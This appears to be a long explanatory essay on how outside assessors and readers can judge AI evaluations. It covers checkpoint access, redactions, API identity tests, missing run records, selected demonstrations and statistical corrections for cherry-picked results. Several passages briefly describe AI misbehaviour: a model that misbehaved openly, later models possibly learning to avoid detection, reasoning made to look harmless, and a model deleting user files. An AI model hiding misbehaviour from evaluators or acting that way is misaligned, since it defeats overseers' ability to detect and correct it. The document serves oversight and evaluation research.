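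Users care most about the final version, but earlier versions also matter because employees may already be using them inside the company, and because a problem that seems to disappear during training may only have become harder to detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, since worse tendencies would probably be noticed too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Assessors can therefore interpret a good score from the last checkpoint more easily if they also have the scores from earlier checkpoints.

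A product name doesn't identify the version either. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while its coding product Codex kept the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a separate system card for the new version, distinguishes the two by month. METR's June evaluation can't have included the new version. Version updates can also change the scores in comparison tables. OpenAI notes in the main GPT-5.6 system card that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

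### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Developers also decide which internal evidence to share with outside assessors. The most detailed recent case is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

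The data included scores for unreleased models. METR didn't try those models itself for this assessment, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. However, METR had separately tested an early snapshot of one of them, Mythos 5.2, before that model's release.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

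Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

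METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so the redactions did not determine its verdict, and the table shows roughly where the gaps are. But a reader can't check how much weight the hidden evidence deserves, and the public figures alone are compatible with a small acceleration or a very large one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who hasn't seen it has little reason to move far from METR's own wide range.

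The choice of models affects this estimate too. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump with the Mythos models. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. A company's public releases are a selected sample of its models, even if the company selected them for commercial reasons unrelated to this question.

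Comparing the public and private versions of a document gives a rare view of what a filter can remove. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

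The public sentence may well have been true, but "not yet 2" could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97. Anthropic used a factor of two as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold already. When a developer reports only whether an estimate is above or below a threshold, an assessor should therefore ask for the estimate and its range.

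The definition of a doubling also matters. Anthropic stated in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. If research runs at twice the old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, so Anthropic's statement and METR's central estimate can both be right.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market and lighter evaluations at set points during development. The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a model report.

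The code requires the developer to update the report if something seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. More training after release, new tools, or more computation for each answer can do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. Reports on the most capable models generally need an update at least every six months.

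Two other provisions affect which versions and outputs assessors see. After release, the developer has to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures. The model report also has to include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples can reveal a badly designed test but will usually miss rare failures. A problem in 2% of outputs would be absent from five random examples about 90% of the time.

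California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The word "substantially" is the weak point, because many small updates can add up to a large change. An assessor should therefore compare each new version with the last one that was fully tested, not just with the one before it.

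### Checking whether two interfaces serve the same model

The most direct remedy is to give assessors the final version before release, then repeat the main tests on the public product. Someone also has to confirm that the two are the same. Arena, for instance, requires developers to promise in writing that the tested and released models are identical. An auditor inside the company can check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the model files, while outsiders see only the outputs and need a statistical test to compare them.

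Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to both interfaces many times. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from one interface, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the other, and $k$ measures how similar two texts are, the difference between the interfaces is

$$D = E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)].$$

Suppose the prompt asks for "heads" or "tails", and $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. One interface answers "heads" 60% of the time and the other 80%. Two answers from the first interface agree 52% of the time, two from the second agree 68% of the time, and an answer from the first agrees with one from the second 56% of the time. The difference is $0.52+0.68-2\times0.56=0.08$. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating the difference each time, to see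 whether chance could produce such a value.

The test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had released.

A cheating provider can swap the model for only some requests. If it does so with probability $q$, $D$ shrinks to $q^2$ times its full value. Swapping one answer in ten therefore leaves 1% of the signal, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers were swapped. Honest providers also sometimes failed it, because different software for running the same model can change the answers.

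Newer methods do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the many legitimate ways of serving a model and scores the answers with a local copy. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the set limit on all 26 ordinary honest interfaces in the study, and it detected a 10% swap with a few hundred requests that cost cents. But an outside evaluator has no local copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. The evaluator can instead save answers from the test interface before release, send the same prompts to the public interface afterwards, and apply the two-sample test.

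A positive result then means only that something changed, which could be a new filter or a harmless change to save memory. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because two versions may agree on ordinary questions and differ on dangerous ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like normal traffic, so that the provider can't recognize the audit and send it to the right model. Safety assessors can't fully follow this advice, since questions about nerve agents don't look like normal traffic. They need to repeat both the safety tests and the identity test.

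### Accounting for missing records

Much of what assessors know comes from the developer. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic. Such scores are more informative if the assessor knows how many benchmarks the company ran in total.

The assessor should therefore ask for a list of every checkpoint and test run, taken from a system that records them automatically, such as the one that assigns computing time. The developer should explain each missing result. Until then, the assessor can calculate a range for the share of runs with a serious incident. If a developer lists 60 test runs and supplies logs for 52, of which three contain a serious incident, the true share is between 5%, if none of the eight missing runs had one, and 18%, if all of them did. In a safety assessment,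 the assessor should plan for the upper figure.

Redactions are easier to judge if the developer marks each one. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 covered five marked redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had seen the hidden text and thought that publishing it would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much. Evidence left out of the document entirely is harder to judge. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers saw only in summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

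The logs that outsiders see don't show some facts, such as whether the developer trained a model to make its reasoning look harmless. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to confirm an "assurance checklist" of statements on such points. A false answer would at least be a clear lie, which is harder to excuse than an omission. The published report left out some of the checklist's details and wording, but Sato, a METR staff member, has listed what was removed and said the removals didn't affect the conclusions.

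### Schedules, security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Training often continues until shortly before release, and a full set of safety tests can take weeks. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days. A reasonable compromise is to run the full set on a nearly finished version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. The repeat needs enough tasks to detect a change. If the two versions get different results on 10% of 200 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A repeat of that size would usually detect a shift of 6 points but could easily miss one of 2. If the first score was close to a threshold, the developer should wait for a longer test.

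OpenAI continued to test GPT-5.6's safeguards during deployment. This helps with attacks that nobody thought of beforehand. It doesn't replace testing the final version before release, because a dangerous ability may cause harm in the first week, and a company can't recall model weights that it has published or lost.

Security is a good reason to keep a helpful-only model off outside computers, but assessors can work on the developer's machines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on this basis. Anthropic argues that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. This arrangement gives outsiders far more access than a few days with a test interface would, but they still depend on the company for it.

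A developer's right to edit or block a report is harder to defend than secrecy about technical details. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on non-public evidence. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had better terms for its May 2026 report on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control.

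Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a trusted assessor with full access lacks the kind of settled standards that financial auditors use, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find mistakes in the assessor's judgement or develop better standards. This is a strong argument for publishing test results and assessment methods, but a weaker one for publishing training recipes, which could help a competitor build a more dangerous model sooner.

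A regulator or a second assessor can read evidence in confidence, so trade secrets don't justify withholding it from everyone outside the company. Anthropic declined to give the British parliament's business committee the unredacted METR report, citing the risk that public disclosure would speed up other developers. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied on December 4 that this risk didn't prevent Anthropic from sharing the report confidentially, and asked for a copy by December 11.

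## Reading demonstrations and lists of successes

An assessor can ask a developer for its full records, but most readers see only what the developer decided to show them, such as a video, a proof or a list of solved problems. If readers can check the output, a chosen example can prove that a system did something once, but not that it usually does it.

A system that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 60 attempts with a probability of

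$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 95\%.$$

An example picked from many failed attempts may look exactly like one from a system that nearly always succeeds. This is harmless for someone who only needs the output, since a correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed. But someone who wants to buy the system or predict what it will do next needs to know the success rate and the cost.

### What the number of attempts adds

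The table gives the 95% confidence limits on the success rate when a developer shows one success, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| What the reader knows | What follows for the success rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly 60 attempts, of which one succeeded | Between 0.04% and 8.9% |
| At most 60 attempts, of which at least one succeeded | Above about 0.09% |
| At least 60 attempts, of which only one succeeded | Below about 7.7% |
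| Nothing about the number of attempts | Above zero |

Readers can sometimes work out a maximum number of attempts from a deadline or a budget, but this may not help much when the developer is rich. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. OpenAI put the cost of each at less than \$2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. If there were 500 such problems, the average cost per solved problem would be about \$102,000, and the whole project would have cost about \$1 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

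### Denominators in AI mathematics

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complains that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. Much of the evidence concerns problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and a community wiki tracks what AI has done with them. The wiki is useful for finding solutions, but *From Solvers to Research* notes that it is selective and doesn't record how many problems people tried.

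Three research teams have published this number. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the agent's own verifier thought might be correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
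| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 |

The success rate is 31.5%, 6.5%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on which answers count as successes and whether the denominator is 200 or 700. Feng and colleagues disclosed the full figures on Tao's advice. They point out that people who argue that AI speeds up science tend to present only the successes and ignore the time experts spend checking wrong answers.

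The table also shows that selection can undermine even the claim that a system solved a problem once. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. An agent that tries 700 problems is likely to find the ones with flawed wording, because those are the easiest to solve. Another eight answers matched solutions already in the literature. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine as experts searched further.

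A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof by computer, which removes errors of logic but not errors in the statement being proved. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran another DeepMind agent on 353 Erdős statements written in Lean. The agent proved or disproved nine. For two problems, its first proofs relied on an unintended meaning of "density", so the team corrected the statements and the agent solved them again. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

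Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a simpler agent on the nine solved statements, and it solved all of them, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This proves that the simpler agent can solve them, but it doesn't show which agent would solve more of the 353, because the team chose the nine for the comparison after the more complex agent had solved them.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the list of conjectures before testing any models. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of \$300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The researchers dropped a third Astra solution because the model's actual price was about twice what they had assumed, which put the solution's cost at \$405, over the budget.

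The two successful attempts cost \$218 and \$247, but the unsuccessful ones used up the whole budget. With those included, each solution cost about \$10,000, more than forty times the average cost of a successful attempt. *First Proof*'s second batch had the same pattern. The most expensive attempt in Abouzaid and colleagues' cost table, at \$951, was on a problem that no system solved.

Adamczewski and Bloom also report further attempts with Astra, some of them with larger budgets, and keep these separate from the benchmark score.

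| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, attempted two to five times each | 0 of 172 |

An announcement that Astra had solved five famous conjectures would have been true, but it would not have distinguished a conjecture that Astra solves every time from one that it solved once in three attempts. It would also have left out the total cost of over \$220,000, or about \$44,000 per solved conjecture.

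The repeated attempts also help compare models. A score of two out of 68 against zero could easily be luck, but Astra solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts, each for less than \$300, and a model equally good at these two would be very unlikely to fail on both. The failures are less conclusive, because if Astra had a 20% chance of solving some other conjecture, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time.

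| Test | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, new solutions | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra's benchmark run | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's ten advances | Not disclosed | 10 | Unknown |

These percentages can't show which system is best, because the problems differ so much. Feng and colleagues tried everything on the website, including obscure problems that an expert could have solved quickly, while Bloom picked conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. What counts as one problem also differs. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements solved by the DeepMind agent belong to seven Erdős problems, of which it unambiguously resolved four.

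### Partly known denominators

A developer may disclose the number of problems but not the number of attempts. In the first *First Proof* test, OpenAI published an answer to each of the ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five were probably correct. It withdraws an earlier judgement that the answer to problem 2 was also probably correct. Some answers were the best of several attempts, and the model solved two problems at the start and at least three more as its training continued, sometimes after staff suggested that it retry a promising strategy. "Five out of ten" therefore describes what OpenAI's staff and successive versions of the model achieved together in about a week, and nobody can derive the success rate of a single attempt from it.

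In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI demonstrated its system The AI Scientist v2 by submitting three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three papers scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) says that staff submitted the papers they considered the "top 3", but it doesn't say how many they chose from.

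The staff's selection of papers does not undermine the claim that an AI system wrote one good enough for this workshop, although the workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions. The success rate is much less certain. One success in three is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%, and even that range applies only to papers that staff had picked.

Staff also picked the most promising outputs at each earlier stage. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replies that the system would have written the same papers without this filtering, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system wrote the paper, but the extra cost could be very large. Suppose that one idea in ten is good, that one experiment in ten on a good idea works, and that one write-up in ten of a good experiment is publishable. Someone who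 picks the best output at each stage needs about 30 outputs to get a publishable paper. Without this selection, the system would have to produce 10 ideas, 100 experiments and 1,000 papers, and someone would still have to find the good paper among the 1,000.

### Robot videos and blind trials

Robot videos raise the same problem. Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly 30% of the time. A company that wants to show ten successful folds can film about 33 attempts and cut out the failures. To film ten successful folds in a row without a cut, the same robot would need about 170,000 takes on average, so an uncut video is much better evidence.

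A reader who can guess the maximum number of takes can calculate a minimum success rate. If the company filmed at most 100 takes of ten folds each and shows one in which every fold succeeds, the robot's success rate per fold is above about 47%, with 95% confidence. This holds only for the conditions in the video, where the robot may have practised on that same shirt or a person may have been controlling it remotely.

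A trial can remove most of these doubts. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared robot controllers that had learned many tasks with controllers that had learned only one. The researchers set up a starting position, ran every controller once from it in random order, and then moved on to the next. Any change in the room's light during the day affected all the controllers about equally, and nobody could save the easy starting positions for a favourite. The person scoring the robot didn't know which controller was running.

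Blind trials still need enough attempts. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), evaluations on real robots often have only 10 to 60. A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere between 56% and 94%. Scoring how far the robot got, instead of only whether it finished, gives more information per attempt. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a comparison of two controllers in which establishing a difference took 80 pass/fail attempts but only 18 with graded scores. The same review recommends writing down the success criteria before the test and having someone other than their author do the scoring.

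### Failures and clean transcripts

A recorded failure proves that the failure can happen, just as a checked success proves that the success can happen. If a model deletes a user's files in one authentic transcript, a thousand clean transcripts don't refute that evidence. But a critic may have tried thousands of prompts to find that one case, so the transcript doesn't show how often such failures occur. An evaluator can learn more by repeating the scenario many times, which gives a failure rate for that scenario, and by sampling from ordinary use.

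Clean transcripts are very weak evidence that a model behaves well if the developer chose which ones to show. A developer whose model misbehaves in 10% of conversations can collect 50 clean ones by reading about 56. A random sample of 50 from the same log would almost certainly include at least one bad conversation.

### Why silence isn't always a bad sign

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a seller might voluntarily reveal even unflattering information. Suppose that the success rates of different companies' products are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Each company knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this. If every company stayed silent, buyers would expect a rate of 50%, so companies above 50% would gain by disclosing theirs. Buyers would then expect 25% from the silent companies, and those above 25% would disclose.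 This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every company except the worst has disclosed its rate.

It depends on buyers knowing that a silent company has something to disclose. Suppose that half of the companies have never measured their success rate. A company with a bad result can now stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. If $t$ is the rate that buyers expect from a silent company, companies with measured rates above $t$ disclose them and the others don't. The silent group then consists of all the companies without a measurement, whose rates average 50%, and those with a measured rate below $t$, which average $t/2$. Buyers' expectations are correct if

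$$t=\frac{0.5\times0.5+0.5\,t\times t/2}{0.5+0.5\,t},$$

which gives $t=\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41%. Every company with a measured rate below 41% stays silent, and buyers overestimate most of them.

A list of successes tells readers less when they don't know how many attempts were made. If everyone knows that a company made 20 attempts and it shows five successes, readers can count the other 15 as failures, so a company with eight successes would show all eight. If nobody knows the number of attempts, five successes could come from five attempts or 500. A company that succeeded five times out of five can't easily prove that it made no other attempts, so readers have little reason to trust it more than its rivals.

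Unravelling can work again once outsiders can count the attempts. It helps to have a fixed public list such as the 68 conjectures, a preregistered plan, or an evaluator that runs the system itself. Unravelling also requires readers to draw the right conclusion when results aren't reported, and many people who watch a product video won't think about the attempts it leaves out.

### When a hand-picked result is more informative than a random one

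An evaluator who knows exactly how a result was picked may learn more from it than from a random result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when this happens. In one of their examples, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, an examiner can either ask questions at random or let the candidate choose favourites from a larger batch.

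If each result is the system's true level plus normally distributed noise, the highest of several results is always more informative than one chosen at random, provided the evaluator knows how it was picked. The best of ten results is 1.54 standard errors too high on average, but the evaluator can subtract that. The corrected result has a standard deviation 0.59 times that of a single random result, because the highest of ten draws usually falls within a fairly narrow range. This makes it about as precise as an average of three random results. Seeing all ten would be better still, since their average has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single result.

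The advantage depends on the shape of the noise. Let $f(x)$ be the density of the noise and $F(x)$ the probability of a value below $x$. Selection helps if the logarithm of the ratio

$$\frac{f(x)}{F(x)}$$

curves downwards as $x$ increases, as it does for normal noise, and hurts if it curves upwards. With exponential noise, which has a heavier upper tail, the best of ten varies 1.24 times as much as a single random result, so the evaluator would do better with a random one.

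The evaluator also has to know the number of candidates. If it could be anything from 1 to 100, the right correction is between 0 and 2.5 standard errors, and this uncertainty easily outweighs the gain in precision. Readers of most published demonstrations don't know how many candidates there were.

For pass/fail tasks, picking the best attempt helps detect rare abilities. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% or 5% of the time. A single random attempt will almost certainly fail in either case. The best of 60 attempts will be a success 45% of the time if the rate is 1%, and 95% of the time if it is 5%. But the best of 60 is useless for telling a 50% success rate from a 90% one, because it will be a success in both cases. Even one random attempt would be more informative.

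## Correcting a score after the choice has been made

An evaluator who knows how someone picked a result can often remove much of the luck from its score. The right method depends on whether the evaluator has the results of every candidate, only the winner's published lead, or a selector they can rerun.

### When every candidate is visible

The operator of a leaderboard usually has a table with one row per task and one column per system. Xu and colleagues use such tables to estimate how much luck helped the leader. Their method is a form of the bootstrap, a technique that treats the available data as the whole population and draws new samples from it. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 systems, it works like this:

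1. Draw 268 tasks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Every system faces the same drawn tasks.
2. Rank the systems by their scores on this sample.
3. Take the system in first place, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

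Suppose a system comes first in one sample with 81%, but solves 79% of all 500 tasks. This exercise treats 79% as the true score, so the other two points are luck. Averaging these differences over many samples shows how much luck typically helps whichever system comes first.

The winners of the samples scored about 1.5 points too high on average, which gives an adjustment of 1.12 points for first place. Since two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, Xu and colleagues average the adjustments for first and second place. This lowers both scores by 0.90 points, to 78.3%.

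An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but the gaps between the top systems are partly luck. If a system leads by one point through luck, the bootstrap treats that point as a real advantage, so the same system wins too many samples and the estimated luck comes out too small. Smaller samples are noisier, so the existing gaps have less effect on which system wins.

Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew every system's true success rate. The table shows the errors in the winner's score, in percentage points.

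| Correction | Average error | Typical size of the error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage, with one prior for all systems | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with smaller samples | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting of the tasks | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The best methods remove nearly all of the bias but much less of the noise. A corrected score is no longer too high on average, but it can still easily be 1.5 points off in either direction.

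The sample size is a matter of judgement. Xu and colleagues draw $N^{0.9}$ tasks from a benchmark of $N$, a rule they fixed before looking at the results. Drawing only 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified would raise the adjustment for first place from 1.12 to 1.91 points. In further simulations, much smaller samples were clearly better only when all the systems were equally good, and did worse when the systems differed a lot. An evaluator should therefore fix the sample size in advance too, since otherwise they could choose the correction after seeing the results.

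### Checking the correction on held-out tasks

Nobody knows the true success rates on a real benchmark, so Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting the tasks at random into two halves. They ranked the systems and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the winner on the other. They did this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. Both figures are for half-length tests, where luck inflates the top score about 1.4 times as much as on the full benchmark.

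The results varied between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks, it fell from 7.83 points to 3.22, leaving the corrected score still much too high. On a customer-service test with 50 airline tasks, the raw score was 4.35 points too high and the corrected score was 1.59 points too low. The correction helped on both 50-task benchmarks, but 50 tasks are too few for any formula to produce a precise score.

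An evaluator can also use the splits to correct the score. The winner's average drop from one half to the other, multiplied by $\sqrt{1/2}$, estimates the inflation on the full benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimate is $0.71\times1.96$, or about 1.4 points. This method is easier to explain than the bootstrap and left the least bias in the simulation, but its adjustment varies more from one benchmark to the next.

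### How many systems could be first

The bootstrap samples also show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues find that both leaders' places range from first to sixth in the middle 80% of the samples.

They then group the systems into tiers, starting from the top and adding systems to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one place. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 systems. These systems needn't be equally good, but the benchmark can't reliably rank them, so a buyer could reasonably choose among them by price.

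The leading tier's size of 13 systems depends partly on convention. It becomes 15 with ranges that cover 90% of the samples and 29 with ranges that cover 99%. It also depends on the assumption that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful because all 500 come from 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let the tasks from each project vary together, the adjustment for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank to four systems. The corrected score is therefore more trustworthy than the exact membership of the tier. On other benchmarks, the score correction can also be sensitive to this assumption. On a test with 114 telecom tasks in three categories, letting the tasks in each category vary together raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

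If one system is far ahead, the bootstrap subtracts slightly too much, but the error is rarely large enough to matter. In the earlier example of two models with true rates of 60% and 50%, luck adds less than 0.01 points to the winner's score, and the bootstrap subtracts 0.18.

A more serious limitation is that the table contains only submitted systems. If one entry is the best of ten private versions, the bootstrap treats it as a single try and can't remove the luck involved in choosing it. A developer can fix this by running the bootstrap on a table of all its own versions.

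### Bonferroni and a single published lead

An outsider without the other versions' results can still check whether the winner's lead over a rival is too large to be luck. If the company tested only one version, the usual method is to divide the lead by its standard error and compare the result with 1.645, a threshold that a model with no real advantage has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the company tested 27 versions and published the best, the threshold has to be higher, because each version had its own chance of a lucky lead.

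The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tries. With 27 versions, each may have only a 0.19% chance of a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 2.90 standard errors. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however closely related the versions are, so the correction always keeps that chance at 5% or less. But the correction can be far too strict. If the 27 versions gave identical answers, the company would in effect have had only one try, and a threshold of 1.645 would be enough.

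Šidák's correction replaces the sum with the exact probability for independent tries. For 27 tries it gives almost the same threshold as Bonferroni, so assuming independence gains very little. To lower the threshold noticeably, an evaluator has to account for how similar the versions are.

### Why 27 versions can count as nine

Yang and Chen do this with a model of where luck comes from. They measure scores in units of their standard error. Version $v$ of the company's model and the rival $q$ then score

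$$S_v=\mu_v+\sqrt{\rho_b}\,Z+\sqrt{\rho_w-\rho_b}\,F+\sqrt{1-\rho_w}\,\varepsilon_v,$$

$$S_q=\mu_q+\sqrt{\rho_b}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho_b}\,\varepsilon_q.$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $\mu_q$ are the true levels. $Z$ is luck that all models share, such as an unusually easy set of tasks. $F$ is luck that only the company's versions share, and each $\varepsilon$ is luck that affects only one model. The correlation between two versions is $\rho_w$, and the correlation between a version and the rival is $\rho_b$.

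In the lead $S_v-S_q$, the term $Z$ cancels. $F$ and the rival's own luck affect every version's lead equally, so they combine into a single shared factor $G$, which has variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$. Only $\varepsilon_v$ differs between versions. The worst case for a false alarm is that all $k$ versions are exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best lead exceeds $x$ is then

$$E_G\!\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho_w}}\right)^{k}\right].$$

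For a given $G$, the leads are independent, so the $k$-th power is the chance that all of them stay below $x$. A computer averages over $G$ and finds the $x$ at which the false-alarm rate is 5%. Dividing that $x$ by $\sqrt{2(1-\rho_b)}$ gives the threshold in standard errors of the lead.

Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model and announces that the best one is 5.3 points ahead of a rival. If both models solve about 70% of 500 tasks and $\rho_b=0.5$, the standard error of the lead is about 2.05 points.

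| Assumption about the 27 versions | Threshold (standard errors) | Threshold (points) | Equivalent number of independent tries | Is a lead of 5.3 points enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the other 26 | 1.645 | 3.4 | 1 | Yes |
| Bonferroni, any correlation | 2.90 | 5.9 | 27 | No |
| Correlation of at least 0.42 | 2.77 | 5.7 | 18.5 | No |
| Correlation of at least 0.56 | 2.68 | 5.5 | 14.0 | No |
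| Correlation of at least 0.71 | 2.54 | 5.2 | 9.2 | Yes |
| Correlation of at least 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.7 | 4.8 | Yes |

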